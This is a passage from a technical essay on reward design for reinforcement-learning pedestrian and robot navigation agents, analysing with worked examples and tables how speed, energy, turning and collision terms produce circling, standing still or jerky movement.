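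The term stops agents from hurrying, but it also penalizes them for waiting. In its squared form, the reward per second is −(v − v*)², before weighting. An agent that waits for a gap to clear has v = 0 and loses 1.33², or about 1.77, every second. If it paces sideways at 1.33 m/s, it loses nothing. Under the energy formula, waiting is better than pacing, because it uses 2.23 joules per kilogram each second instead of 4.46.

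An agent needn't be completely blocked for this to matter. Suppose it is 4 metres from a gap that will open in four seconds. If it walked straight there at 1.33 m/s, it would arrive a second early. It could slow to 1 m/s, walk at 1.33 m/s and wait for a second, or keep walking at 1.33 m/s but weave at about 41 degrees to either side so that the walk takes four seconds.

| How the agent spends the four seconds | Squared speed penalty | Energy use (J/kg) |
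| --- | --- | --- |
| Walks straight at 1 m/s | 0.44 | 14.0 |
| Walks straight at 1.33 m/s, then waits | 1.76 | 15.6 |
| Weaves at 1.33 m/s | 0 | 17.8 |

The speed penalty is lowest for the path that uses the most energy. With an exponent of 1, slowing down and waiting both receive a penalty of 1.32, and weaving still receives none.

The algebra in the 2023 paper explains why. Multiply the squared term by 1.26 to put it in the units of the energy formula, and expand it:

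−1.26(v − v*)² = −(2.23 + 1.26v²) + 3.35v.

The bracket on the right is energy use. The last part adds 3.35 for every metre walked, which equals the energy used per metre at the comfortable speed. The speed term is therefore an energy penalty that is fully offset at that speed, whichever way the agent is heading. A progress reward avoids this flaw because it depends only on the component of movement towards the goal. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) say the speed term leads to "bicycle-like" behaviour, in which the agent lengthens its path to keep up its speed when it should slow down. Their agents can't walk backwards, so they have to turn to keep moving near the same spot.

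The earlier study missed this problem because of how it chose the exponent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) looked for the exponent that made the reward most closely resemble energy use and arrived at 1.92. They compared the two only for an agent walking straight to its goal, and only between 1 and 2 m/s because they considered lower speeds less relevant. The comparison therefore excluded waiting and detours, so the fit is useful for choosing a walking speed but doesn't show what an agent will do when it has to wait. In later training runs, exponents above 1 could reduce energy use, though the best value depended on the scene.

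#### Measuring heading as well as speed

One remedy is to compare velocities, which have a direction, instead of speeds. Pei Xu and Ioannis Karamouzas used such a reward in 2021. The target velocity has speed v* and points straight at the goal, and the penalty grows with the distance between the agent's velocity and this target. Waiting in front of a gap still gives a squared distance of 1.77, but walking sideways at 1.33 m/s gives 3.54. In the expanded formula, only movement towards the goal now reduces the penalty.

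Their full reward puts the distance inside an exponential. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) noticed that the published signs were wrong, so the formula as printed would reward agents for straying as far as possible from the target velocity. The released code used different signs. Agents trained with values close to the originals did not reliably walk to their goals, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues got better results with a third combination of signs and a much larger weight. Their scores for this reward therefore come from an adapted version.

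#### Results in the five scenes

Two rewards in the 2023 experiments differ mainly in how they treat slow walking. "Speed matching" penalises any deviation from the comfortable speed, while "speeding penalty" penalises only exceeding it. Both also reward progress. The table gives their Energy+ scores (lower is better), the scores for the velocity version, and the best score among the ten rewards in each scene.

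| Scene | Speed matching | Speeding penalty | Velocity matching | Best of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 60.13 | 58.55 | 63.50 | 58.20 |
| Crossing | 81.04 | 88.47 | 77.18 | 65.81 |
| Corridor | 68.35 | 98.71 | 85.33 | 63.29 |
| Moving car | 126.28 | 119.72 | 107.66 | 85.05 |
| Choke point | 276.55 | 130.03 | 129.90 | 94.53 |

Speed matching came second of the ten rewards in the corridor. As the algebra predicts, it did badly in the two scenes where agents have to wait, and only a reward that left agents standing still throughout did worse. At the choke point, where 20 agents have to take turns at a narrow opening, speed matching's score was more than twice that of the speeding penalty.

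The paper does not explain the figure of 276.55, and pacing alone can't account for it. An agent with typical energy parameters that walked at its comfortable speed for the full 20 seconds would use about 89 joules per kilogram. The rest must come from sharp accelerations or from the penalty for agents that never arrive, both of which count towards Energy+. The score shows that speed matching failed badly at the choke point, but it doesn't show that circling was the reason. Agents that circled near the opening could have blocked one another and run out of time, though the paper reports no success rate or loop count for this case.

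Removing the penalty for slow walking isn't a safe fix. In the corridor, the speeding penalty, which leaves slow walking unpenalized, scored 30 points worse than speed matching, presumably because agents slowed down too readily when two groups met head-on. Lowering the weight of the speed term doesn't remove the loophole either, because at any weight the term doesn't penalize a detour at the comfortable speed.

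### Shaking and the cost of acceleration

Knox and colleagues warn that a reward that omits some quality of behaviour neither encourages nor discourages it. In their example, a self-driving car rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort may learn to accelerate and brake violently. Crowd rewards have often omitted smoothness, so agents may shake even when their actions are not randomly sampled.

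The ordinary energy formula hardly penalizes shaking, because it depends only on the current speed. An agent that alternates between 1.13 and 1.53 m/s every tenth of a second appears to tremble, but the formula gives an energy use only about 1% higher than for steady walking at 1.33 m/s.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) therefore derived a correction by treating the walker as a body slowed by a drag force proportional to its speed. To keep a steady speed v, the walker must replace the energy lost to drag. With a drag coefficient of 1.26, this takes 1.26v² joules per second per kilogram of body mass, which is the second term of the original formula.

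Now let the velocity change from v₀ to v during a time step of length Δt. Per kilogram of body mass, the walker's push F and the drag together give

v = v₀ + FΔt − 1.26v₀Δt.

Writing a for the acceleration (v − v₀)/Δt, the push must be F = a + 1.26v₀. The power it delivers is the push multiplied by the velocity. Taking the absolute value, so that braking never gives energy back, and adding the cost of being upright gives the corrected energy use per second:

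2.23 + |v·a + 1.26v₀·v|.

The formula uses dot products because v, v₀ and a have directions. At a steady velocity, a is zero and the formula reduces to the original. Speeding up adds the energy needed to increase the walker's kinetic energy. If the walker stops pushing, drag slows it by about 13% in a tenth of a second, and its energy use is only the basic 2.23. Slowing down more sharply takes effort and uses more energy.

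Applied to invented examples with steps of a tenth of a second, the formulas give these results:

| Movement, at an average of 1.33 m/s unless waiting | Squared speed penalty, per second | Energy use, J/kg per second | Corrected energy use, J/kg per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | 1.77 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Walking straight | 0 | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| Walking in a circle, turning 10° per step | 0 | 4.46 | 4.7 |
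| Alternating between 1.13 and 1.53 m/s | 0.04 | 4.51 | 7.6 |
| Zigzagging 20° left and right on alternate steps | 0 | 4.46 | 8.1 |

The correction heavily penalizes trembling and zigzagging. It adds little to the penalty for a smooth circle, and with very short time steps it would add almost nothing, because a body that turns at constant speed gains no kinetic energy. The basic energy penalty discourages circling, because walking uses more energy than waiting.

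The formula would not count the braking of an agent that stopped completely within a single step. It multiplies the push by the velocity at the end of the step, which would be zero, so the total would be only 2.23. The agents in the study choose their acceleration, not their velocity, which makes such stops harder. This flaw could matter more in a simulator that lets agents set their speed directly.

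Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the correction in the circle scene. They trained agents first on progress and a speeding penalty, then switched to an energy reward with or without the correction. Mean acceleration was 0.339 m/s² with the correction and 0.679 m/s² without it. The smoother agents did not take longer or less efficient walks. Measured by the original formula, the two groups used 49.8 and 50.5 joules per kilogram, a difference well within the margin of error.

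This is the clearest evidence in the crowd literature that a single reward term can reduce jerky movement, because the two versions differ only in that term. However, the researchers measured acceleration in only one scene, and a lower average could mean less trembling or fewer hard starts and stops. They report a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01), but the test compares individual accelerations, which are not independent within a run. The p-value is therefore less persuasive than the size of the effect, which is a halving of the average acceleration.

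The correction also made training harder in one case. When agents trained on the energy reward from the start, without the simpler first stage, their final Energy+ score in the circle scene was 74.6 with the correction and 67.1 without it. Lower scores are better, and Energy+ includes the correction, so the agents trained with it should have had the advantage.

### Penalties on turning

Robot designers often target turning instead. The reward in *DenseCAvoid* includes a penalty meant to stop oscillation. If ω is the robot's turning rate in radians per second, the penalty at each step is

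0.1|ω| if |ω| is above 0.3, and nothing otherwise.

The formula penalizes the turning rate itself, although Sathyamoorthy and colleagues describe it as penalizing sudden, large changes in that rate. A robot that switches between turning left and right at 0.3 radians per second at every step gets no penalty, while one that turns steadily at 0.35 is penalized every time. A robot can also circle without penalty. At the top speed of 1 m/s, turning at 0.3 radians per second takes it around a circle with a radius of 3.3 metres in 21 seconds.

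The robot can't turn faster than 0.4 radians per second, so the penalty applies only to a narrow range of turning speeds. The penalty is at most 0.04 per step, and the robot gets a reward of 2.5 for each metre of progress, so 1.6 centimetres of progress offsets the largest penalty.

The results don't show whether the turning penalty helped, because Sathyamoorthy and colleagues did not train a robot without it. They compared robots with and without a system that predicts where pedestrians will walk. When pedestrians suddenly appeared 1 to 1.5 metres ahead, the robot with predictions got stuck or oscillated in 5% of trials, compared with 33% for one with the same kinds of sensors but no predictions. Their measure also counts getting stuck and oscillating together. A designer would want to separate them, since a turning penalty could reduce one while increasing the other.

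Sathyamoorthy and colleagues limited turning to 0.4 radians per second to prevent oscillation, but the limit also prevented the sharp turns that the robots needed to get out of the way of nearby pedestrians. When a pedestrian appeared less than a metre away, every robot failed in every trial, and the researchers attribute these failures to the limit.

Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, penalise changes in how sharply the path bends. They draw a circle through three consecutive positions of the robot. One divided by the circle's radius is the curvature, written κ, which is zero on a straight line and large in a tight bend. Moving one position along the path gives another curvature, and the difference between the two is Δκ. The penalty is proportional to

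1 − e^(−|Δκ|), whenever this exceeds 0.5.

The penalty applies only when the curvature changes by more than about 0.69 per metre from one set of positions to the next, so small corrections go unpenalised. Above this threshold, the penalty rises to a fixed maximum, so a single emergency swerve can't outweigh the rest of the reward.

Penalizing the change in curvature, Δκ, targets abrupt changes more directly than limiting the turning rate does. But a steady circle has constant curvature, so it incurs no penalty, however tight it is. The printed formula also doesn't distinguish left bends from right bends. In a perfectly regular zigzag, every bend is equally sharp, so Δκ is zero and the robot incurs no penalty. A learned zigzag is unlikely to be that regular, but giving left and right bends opposite signs would make the formula penalize even a regular one.

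Unlike Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues tested their term separately by training the same robot controller with and without it. The table shows the results for controllers trained and tested with the same number of simulated pedestrians. "Abrupt bends" is the percentage of path segments where curvature changed by more than a set amount.

| | 5 pedestrians, without | 5 pedestrians, with | 20 pedestrians, without | 20 pedestrians, with |
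| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | 92.9% | 97.0% | 87.0% | 90.2% |
| Collided | 6.6% | 3.0% | 12.9% | 9.8% |
| Abrupt bends | 0.21% | 0.49% | 2.79% | 0.84% |
| Average time | 12.7 s | 13.9 s | 17.2 s | 13.4 s |
| Came uncomfortably close to a person | 5.6% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 9.0% |

In the dense crowd, the penalty cut abrupt bends by 70%, and the robot arrived sooner and collided less often, though it came uncomfortably close to people slightly more often. In the sparse crowd, collisions fell by more than half, but abrupt bends became more common, even though the penalty was meant to reduce them. Chance in training may explain part of this. The ten random seeds varied the test scenes, not the training runs, and the controller without the penalty trained unstably in the sparse crowd. Repeating the training, as the crowd study did with eight runs per version, would show how much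 of the difference comes from the penalty.

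## Why do agents stand still when the reward charges for effort?

An agent rewarded only for saving energy may stand still for two reasons. Early in training, it hasn't yet learned how to reach its goal, so moving uses more energy than resting without getting it there. Even after it has learned the way, discounting can make the total penalty for a long rest smaller than the penalty for a short walk.

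### Why energy looks like the right reward

The simplest energy reward is the negative of the energy used, which is −(2.23 + 1.26v²) per second at speed v. It is attractive because it measures speed, detours and waiting in the same unit, joules per kilogram of body mass, so the designer doesn't have to choose weights for them. Unlike the speed term, it also favours waiting over pacing.

There is evidence that people save energy too. Carlisle and Kuo (2023), in *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*, note that people's preferred steady walking speed, about 1.25 m/s, is close to the speed that uses the least energy per metre. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work suggesting that people who have to avoid others tend to choose the path that takes the least energy.

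Energy doesn't explain everything about walking speed. Carlisle and Kuo recorded ten people walking ten different distances, the longest 12.7 metres. On short walks, people never reached 1.25 m/s. Their speed rose and fell in a rounded curve, which a model reproduced by minimising energy plus a fixed penalty for every second the walk took. The penalty represents how hurried the walker is, which could explain why some people habitually walk faster than others. A pure energy reward has no such term, so it describes a walker who is in no hurry.

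That would still be good enough for many crowds if the agents walked.

### Moving without arriving

Take an agent 8 metres from its goal, with a time limit of 20 seconds. Once it arrives, it stops using energy. Without discounting, its energy use depends on what it does:

| What the agent does | Energy use (J/kg) |
| --- | --- |
| Walks straight to the goal at 1.33 m/s | 26.8 |
| Stands still for 20 seconds | 44.6 |
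| Wanders at 1.33 m/s for 20 seconds without arriving | 89.2 |

Walking to the goal earns the highest return, but an untrained agent can't yet do it. Nearly all its early attempts end in the outcome in the third row, and among these, the ones with less movement earn a higher return. Training therefore teaches the agent to slow down. Once it has learned to stand still, it hardly ever reaches its goal by accident, so it has little chance to learn that arriving earns more.

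Suppose an agent can only stand still or walk at 1.33 m/s, and when it walks, it either goes straight to the goal or misses it and wanders until time runs out. If it reaches the goal in fewer than about 71% of attempts, walking uses more energy on average than standing still, so the agent does better to stand still.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) call standing still an "attractive local optimum", meaning that small changes to the policy lower the return, although a large change would raise it. By the repaired-path test, this is a training failure, not reward hacking, because a path to the goal has a higher return. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, use "reward hacking" more loosely for robots that save energy by staying put without learning their task.

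The problem also occurs in robotics. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a four-legged robot could learn to stand still and ignore the reward for following a commanded speed, because standing still reduced several penalties at once.

### The time limit

Even without discounting, walking is only better than resting if the time limit is long enough. Write e_s for the energy cost of standing, 2.23 joules per kilogram per second, and e_w for the coefficient of v², 1.26. Walking at the comfortable speed v* uses twice as much per second as standing, or 2e_s. A walk of d metres takes d/v* seconds and uses 2e_s·d/v*. Standing until the time limit T uses e_s·T. Walking therefore uses less energy when

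T > 2d/v*.

The time limit has to be at least twice as long as the walk takes. For an 8-metre walk, the break-even limit is 12 seconds, so a 20-second limit is enough. For a 20-metre corridor, it is 30 seconds, so with a 20-second limit the agent would get a higher reward by standing still, however well it had been trained.

Adding a penalty for time, as in the model by Carlisle and Kuo, doesn't remove this condition. A penalty of c per second raises the best walking speed to √((e_s + c)/e_w), but the total penalty per second for walking at that speed is still exactly twice that for standing. The break-even limit is therefore still twice the duration of the walk, which is now shorter. If c is 2.23, the best speed is 1.88 m/s and the limit for 8 metres falls from 12 seconds to 8.5.

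### Discounting

Now apply a discount factor of 0.99 per step, with steps of a tenth of a second. A walking agent uses all its energy in the first six seconds, when discounting has had little effect. A resting agent spreads its energy use over 20 seconds, and by the end each joule counts for only 13% as much as at the start. The discounted cost of walking at 1.33 m/s is about 20.1, and that of resting is about 19.2, so resting wins. (These figures treat discounting as continuous. Adding up the steps one by one raises both by about 0.1.)

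The margin is small. An agent that slowed to 0.9 m/s would incur a total penalty of 19.1, slightly less than for resting. In the one-agent calculation by Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022), resting is clearly better. They also used a distance of 8 metres, 200 steps and γ = 0.99, but their steps lasted a twelfth of a second. The same walk therefore takes more steps, so discounting favours resting more.

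| | Undiscounted, 20 s limit | Discounted, 0.1 s steps | Discounted, 1/12 s steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk at 1.33 m/s | 26.8 | 20.1 | 19.1 |
| Walk at 0.9 m/s | 28.9 | 19.1 | 17.7 |
| Stand still | 44.6 | 19.2 | 16.0 |

A designer who shortens the time step to get smoother movement but keeps γ at 0.99 therefore makes standing still more attractive.

A longer time limit helps only over short distances. Walking is penalised twice as heavily per second as standing, so even with no time limit, it gives a higher return only if the agent arrives before half the total discount weight of all future steps has passed. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half the weight, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the agent has 6.9 seconds, enough to walk 9.2 metres at its comfortable speed. Walking more slowly extends this to at most 10.7 metres, and beyond that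 distance no steady walk gives a higher return than standing still forever.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a task allows an agent to cycle forever instead of reaching its goal, some costs and discount factors make the cycle the best policy. The paper's example has six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A move from position x costs x + 1, so going from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The agent can also push against the wall at position 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per move. Without discounting, the total cost of pushing is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 10, while going to the goal costs 11.4.

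#### A robot that waited until the last moment

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, saw a related effect in a four-legged robot. The robot had six seconds to reach a target and received its task reward only in the last second, for being close to it. The reward function also penalized effort and abrupt movement throughout the episode, and these penalties were larger when the robot walked. The robot learned to wait and then run to the target at the last moment, because discounting gave later penalties less weight.

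They penalized the robot by 1 per step whenever it moved slower than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from its target. This is reasonable for a robot alone on a test course, but less so for a crowd. The penalty would apply to a pedestrian waiting at a doorway to let others through, but not to one shuffling back and forth at 0.11 m/s.

### The guiding potential

Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) kept energy as the reward but added a guiding potential scaled to the energy formula, at

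2√(e_s·e_w) = 2√(2.23 × 1.26) ≈ 3.35 per metre.

This is exactly the energy that a walker uses per metre at the comfortable speed. An agent walking straight to its goal at speed v then earns, per second,

−e_s − e_w·v² + 2√(e_s·e_w)·v.

As with the squared speed term, this is a perfect square with a minus sign:

−(√e_s − √e_w·v)² = −e_w(v − v*)².

The reward is zero when an agent heads straight for its goal at the comfortable speed. It is negative at every other speed, and −2.23 when the agent stands still. An agent moving at speed v and at an angle θ to its goal loses a further 3.35v(1 − cos θ), so circling and weaving lower the reward.

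The discount factor and the time limit no longer matter for the straight walk, because every step of it earns zero. The agent can't do better than zero, and it gets zero only by walking straight to its goal at 1.33 m/s. This also deals with the problem of early training, because a step in the right direction immediately earns more than a resting step. An agent can therefore learn to walk towards its goal before it has ever reached it.

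Without discounting, the potential adds the same total reward to every route to the goal, as the shaping theorem implies, so the route that uses the least energy still has the highest return.

#### How exact the scale has to be

With steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.99, an agent 8 metres from its goal does best walking at about 1.2 m/s if the potential gives a reward of 2 per metre, and at about 1.5 m/s if it gives 5. An error of this size changes the walking speed but doesn't stop the agents. A more important threshold is half the correct value, about 1.68 per metre. Below it, an agent gets less reward for a step towards the goal at 1.33 m/s than for a resting step, so it can't learn that walking is worthwhile until it has reached the goal.

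When agents have different energy parameters, as in the 2023 study, each agent needs its own potential. A single shared value would make some agents move too fast and others too slowly.

#### Where the calculation stops holding

The result of exactly zero assumes a clear, straight path and an agent that is already moving. Under the energy formula corrected for acceleration, getting up to speed takes about 0.9 joules per kilogram. The formula also correctly adds 2.23 joules per kilogram for each second spent waiting for other people.

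Walls also encourage standing still if the potential uses straight-line distance. An agent that has to walk directly away from its goal loses 8.9 per second, because it both uses energy and gives back progress reward. Retreating 4 metres to get out of a dead end loses about 23 after discounting, while resting for the full 20 seconds loses 19.2. Standing still again gives the higher return, even if every step after the retreat earns zero. Measuring distance along the shortest walkable path avoids this, since the agent then makes progress from its first step.

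#### Results in the crowd study

Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) trained agents with a reward that penalized energy use, both with and without the potential. Without it, the agents stood still and scored between about 450 and 463 on Energy+, where lower is better. An agent that rests for 20 seconds uses about 45 joules per kilogram, so roughly nine tenths of each score is the penalty for not arriving. The best curriculum, which started agents on a simpler reward and then switched them to the energy reward with the potential, scored between 58 and 111.

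The potential was enough to get agents moving without a curriculum. Agents trained on energy and the potential from the start scored about 75 to 96 in the circle, corridor and moving-car scenes, far below 450.

The comparison doesn't show which of the two causes kept the agents still, because the potential removes both. All the reward functions in the study also included a reward for arriving, which can outweigh the effect of discounting over short distances. For an 8-metre walk, an arrival reward of 2 would make walking at the comfortable speed better than resting. For a 16-metre walk, it would have to be about 40, because the longer walk increases both the discounting of the arrival reward and the total penalty for effort. An arrival reward that works in a small scene may therefore fail in a larger one, whereas the potential needs no adjustment because it rewards each metre of progress.

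Other pedestrian models also penalise effort while giving the agent a reason to move. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) describes an agent that receives an arrival reward of 20 − T only if it crosses the road, where T is the time taken, minus a penalty for walking effort. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) gives each pedestrian its own weight on effort. A high enough weight would presumably leave a pedestrian standing at the kerb even when the road was clear, so the range of weights needs checking against the arrival reward.

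### Penalties for not finishing

A more direct remedy is to penalize an agent at the end of the episode if it hasn't arrived. The penalty can be an estimate of the energy the agent would still have needed, assuming either that it would walk the remaining distance in a straight line at its comfortable speed or that it would continue at the pace it had kept so far.

#### Assuming a comfortable walk

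The first estimate subtracts 3.35 for each metre left when time runs out. This is lenient, because it assumes that a slow or blocked agent would suddenly have a clear path. An agent one metre from a jammed doorway loses only 3.35 if time runs out, whereas queueing for another ten seconds would have lost it more than 22. It therefore gets a higher reward by staying near the door until the episode ends.

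Discounting makes this loophole larger because, after 200 steps at γ = 0.99, the final charge counts for only 13% of its nominal value. In the following example, the goal is 16 metres away and the time limit is 20 seconds. In the last column, the guiding potential replaces the final charge.

| What the agent does | Discounted cost with the final charge | Discounted cost with the potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
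| Walks to the goal at 1.33 m/s | 31.1 | 0 |
| Stands still | 26.4 | 19.2 |
| Creeps at 0.4 m/s and ends halfway | 24.5 | 9.4 |

With the final charge, the best of the three strategies is to approach the goal slowly. The agent avoids most of the effort of walking and receives only a small estimated charge for the 8 metres it has not walked. It appears to be heading for its goal but never gets there.

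Without discounting, the final charge and the potential are equivalent. The potential adds 3.35 for each metre covered and the final charge subtracts 3.35 for each metre not covered, so the two returns differ only by a constant. With discounting, their timing matters. The potential rewards each metre as the agent walks it, so discounting reduces that reward and the charge for effort by the same proportion.

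#### Assuming the agent's own pace

The second estimate closes the loophole for slow walkers. If an agent used 60 joules per kilogram to cover half the distance, it is charged another 60 for the remaining half. But an agent that made no progress would get an infinite charge, so the designer has to set a maximum.

Every agent at the maximum receives the same penalty, whether it stood still or tried to walk and got nowhere. Trying uses more energy, so an agent that doesn't yet know the way does better by resting, and the early training problem returns. The estimate also penalizes an agent too heavily if it queued for 15 seconds and had just got through the door when time ran out, because the calculation treats the agent as if it would have kept queueing at the same rate. If the designer measures pace over the last few seconds to be fairer to such agents, an agent that has rested until then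 can improve its estimate with a short sprint at the end.

Rudin and colleagues found a similar trick in their robot. When the period in which it earned the task reward was too short, it learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. They made the period long enough that the robot had to stop at the target and stay upright.

Energy per metre has also served as a training reward. *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards* (2024) describes a simulated walker with muscles that trained first on energy used per unit of time, which steadied its movements. It then trained on energy per distance, calculated once at the end of each episode, which encouraged it to travel further on the same energy. For a crowd, the distance would have to be progress towards the goal, because if it were total distance walked, an agent could do well by walking in circles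 at 1.33 m/s.

Penalties for not finishing are more useful for evaluating a trained crowd than for training one. An evaluation score needs no discounting, and agents can't adapt to its loopholes unless the designer also trains them on it.

### Learning to walk before saving energy

A curriculum trains agents on an easier problem before the real one. Here the first stage rewards them for reaching the goal, and the second adds the cost of effort. When the second stage begins, the agents already reach the goal in most attempts, so the relevant comparison is 26.8 with 44.6 rather than 89.2 with 44.6.

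Robot designers use the same method. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* multiplies all the penalties by a factor that starts at zero and rises slowly to one. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), on electric vehicles, sets the weight of the energy term to zero for the first four phases of training. It raises the weight to 0.3 in the fifth, after the controller has learned to follow a path, keep its speed and recover from disturbances.

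Freitag and colleagues tested the method most thoroughly. They divided each reward into a task part and a behaviour part, which covered qualities such as smoothness and low effort. They trained agents on the task part alone until progress levelled off, then gradually raised the weight of the behaviour part to its final value. The table compares this with training on the full reward from the start.

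| Task | Weight of the behaviour part | Success, full reward throughout | Success, task first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile robot driving to a goal | average over 25%, 50% and 75% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Four tasks with a robot arm | 25% | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| The same four tasks | 75% | near 0% | near 0% |

The exact timing of the switch mattered little. Switching too early, after 250,000 steps, gave worse results than switching later, but still better results than having no first stage. A sudden switch did almost as well as a gradual one. The averages come from only three training runs per setting, but the improvement on the robot-arm tasks is too large for the small sample to matter much.

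As the last row shows, a curriculum changes where the second stage of training starts, but not which behaviour the final reward favours. If standing still has the higher return under that reward, the second stage can train agents out of the good habits they learned in the first. Freitag and colleagues report that the curriculum lowered the total reward in some tasks, mostly where agents trained on the full reward had collected the behaviour part without learning the task. In those cases, the agents that ignored the task scored higher, so the reward weights were at fault.

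Results with reward curricula also vary between studies. Freitag and colleagues mention that Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani trained autonomous trucks with a three-stage reward curriculum and found it largely ineffective. In the 2023 crowd study, starting with the simpler reward improved the score in the circle from 74.6 to about 58 (lower is better). It also helped in the corridor, but not in the moving-car scene.

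Freitag and colleagues' algorithms store past attempts and recalculate their rewards when the weights change, which made training steadier afterwards. Most crowd simulators can't use this part of the method because they train with proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from recent attempts by the current policy. Their agents have to gather new experience after each change.

### Turning discounting off

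Discounting can make resting attractive, and a designer could remove it by setting γ = 1. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) listed this among the possible solutions, along with longer time limits and a curriculum. With γ = 1, walking scores better than resting in the 8-metre example, with a total penalty of 26.8 compared with 44.6. Late effort also counts as much as early effort, as a crowd designer wants.

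Setting γ = 1 doesn't by itself help an untrained agent, because wandering still incurs twice the penalty of resting. After a curriculum, it can work without a guiding potential, because the agents can already reach their goals and arriving has the better return. The time limit still has to be more than twice as long as the walk.

Training without discounting is less stable. The learning algorithm has to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation, and without discounting that estimate depends equally on everything until the end of the episode, including what dozens of neighbours will do. Rudin and colleagues say the discount factor must be below 1 for stability, although they too would have preferred to count energy without discounting. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) warns that moving the discount factor close to 1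 can slow learning and make it unstable. That warning concerns tasks that never end, and a crowd episode with a 20-second limit is an easier case.

A discount factor slightly below 1 is a reasonable compromise. With γ = 0.999, the penalty is 26.0 for walking 8 metres and 40.4 for resting for 20 seconds, so the comparison is close to the undiscounted one. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that a discount factor close to 1 may stop agents from ignoring the goal, but they regard this as a heuristic and would prefer designers to minimise a real physical cost without discounting.

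For tasks repeated forever, they discuss minimising the average cost per step, and *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) also recommends average reward for tasks without an end. In a crowd, this would mean sending each agent back to its start whenever it arrived. But resting uses the least energy per second, so the agent would need a bonus for each arrival, and the size of the bonus would set its speed. For an 8-metre walk, a bonus of 13.4 makes 0.67 m/s the best speed, and a bonus of 26.8 makes it 1.33 m/s. The correct bonus is 3.35 per metre walked, the same amount that the guiding potential gives along the way.

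## Why does avoidance learned from penalties look unnatural?

A collision penalty lowers an agent's reward when it collides, but the agent can avoid the penalty equally well by waiting, turning back, running past in front of others or never setting off. Which of these it learns depends on the other reward terms, which the designer usually added for different reasons.

### A widely copied robot reward

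Many researchers who train robots to move among pedestrians use the same short reward. If d is the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person, the robot receives at each step:

- −0.25 if it collides with someone
- −0.1 + d/2 if the gap is under 0.2 metres
- 1 if it reaches its goal
- 0 otherwise

The penalty for closeness grows from zero at 0.2 metres to 0.1 at the point of contact. Zhou and colleagues used this reward as the base for their curvature penalty in 2025, and *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* builds on a close variant. *Effects of a Social Force Model reward in Robot Navigation*, by Gil and Sanfeliu, uses a version of the reward that multiplies the closeness penalty by 0.25. A robot that stays 10 centimetres from someone for four steps loses 0.05 with this multiplier and 0.2 without it, and 0.2 is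 nearly as much as it would lose for a collision.

The reward does not account for the robot's speed, how sharply it turns, or whether it passes in front of a person or behind. It counts only the nearest person, so squeezing through a group is penalised no more than passing one member of it. Beyond 0.2 metres, distance makes no difference, so a robot that passes 21 centimetres from someone's back at full speed gets the same reward as one that leaves two metres. *KinematicRL* (2026), which also penalises closeness, describes distance as a "practical geometric surrogate for human comfort".

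#### Turning back and coming too close

Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, attribute two unnatural behaviours to this reward: frequent 180-degree turns to avoid collisions, and invasive closeness. They measured the closeness but did not count the turns.

The table gives the share of time robots spent within 0.3 metres of a simulated person. CADRL, SARL and RGL are earlier robot controllers that the researchers trained on the hand-written reward. The last robot used a reward learned from people's preferences.

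| Controller | 5 people | 10 people | 15 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CADRL | 20.3% | 25.8% | 43.5% |
| SARL | 13.7% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| RGL | 28.8% | 35.4% | 47.4% |
| Learned reward | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The reward permits some of this closeness, because it applies no penalty between 0.2 and 0.3 metres. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the controllers also used different learning methods and the last one learned from human demonstrations. All of them had a 90-degree field of view, whereas earlier experiments gave robots a full view of their surroundings.

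The evidence for the turns is indirect. When Wang and colleagues tested a physical robot with ten participants, they protected the hardware by stopping the robot whenever its policy output a turn of more than 90 degrees. One participant complained that the SARL robot "always stopped immediately". Some of those stops may have been reversals that the safeguard blocked, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many.

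The repaired-path test can show whether the reward favours turning back. Suppose a robot is 40 steps from its goal, γ is 0.99, and someone crosses its path after 20 steps.

| What the robot does | Discounted return |
| --- | --- |
| Carries on and passes at 10 cm for one step | 0.628 |
| Stops for one step, then carries on | 0.662 |
| Takes one step back, then carries on | 0.656 |

Turning back earns a higher return than passing close to someone, but stopping earns more than either. The reward therefore explains a reversal only where stopping would leave the robot too close to someone. Elsewhere, the reversal is a training failure, but the returns for stopping and turning back differ by only 0.006, which gives training a weak signal for correcting it. The simulator also let the robot change direction instantly without a penalty.

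#### Filling in the missing terms

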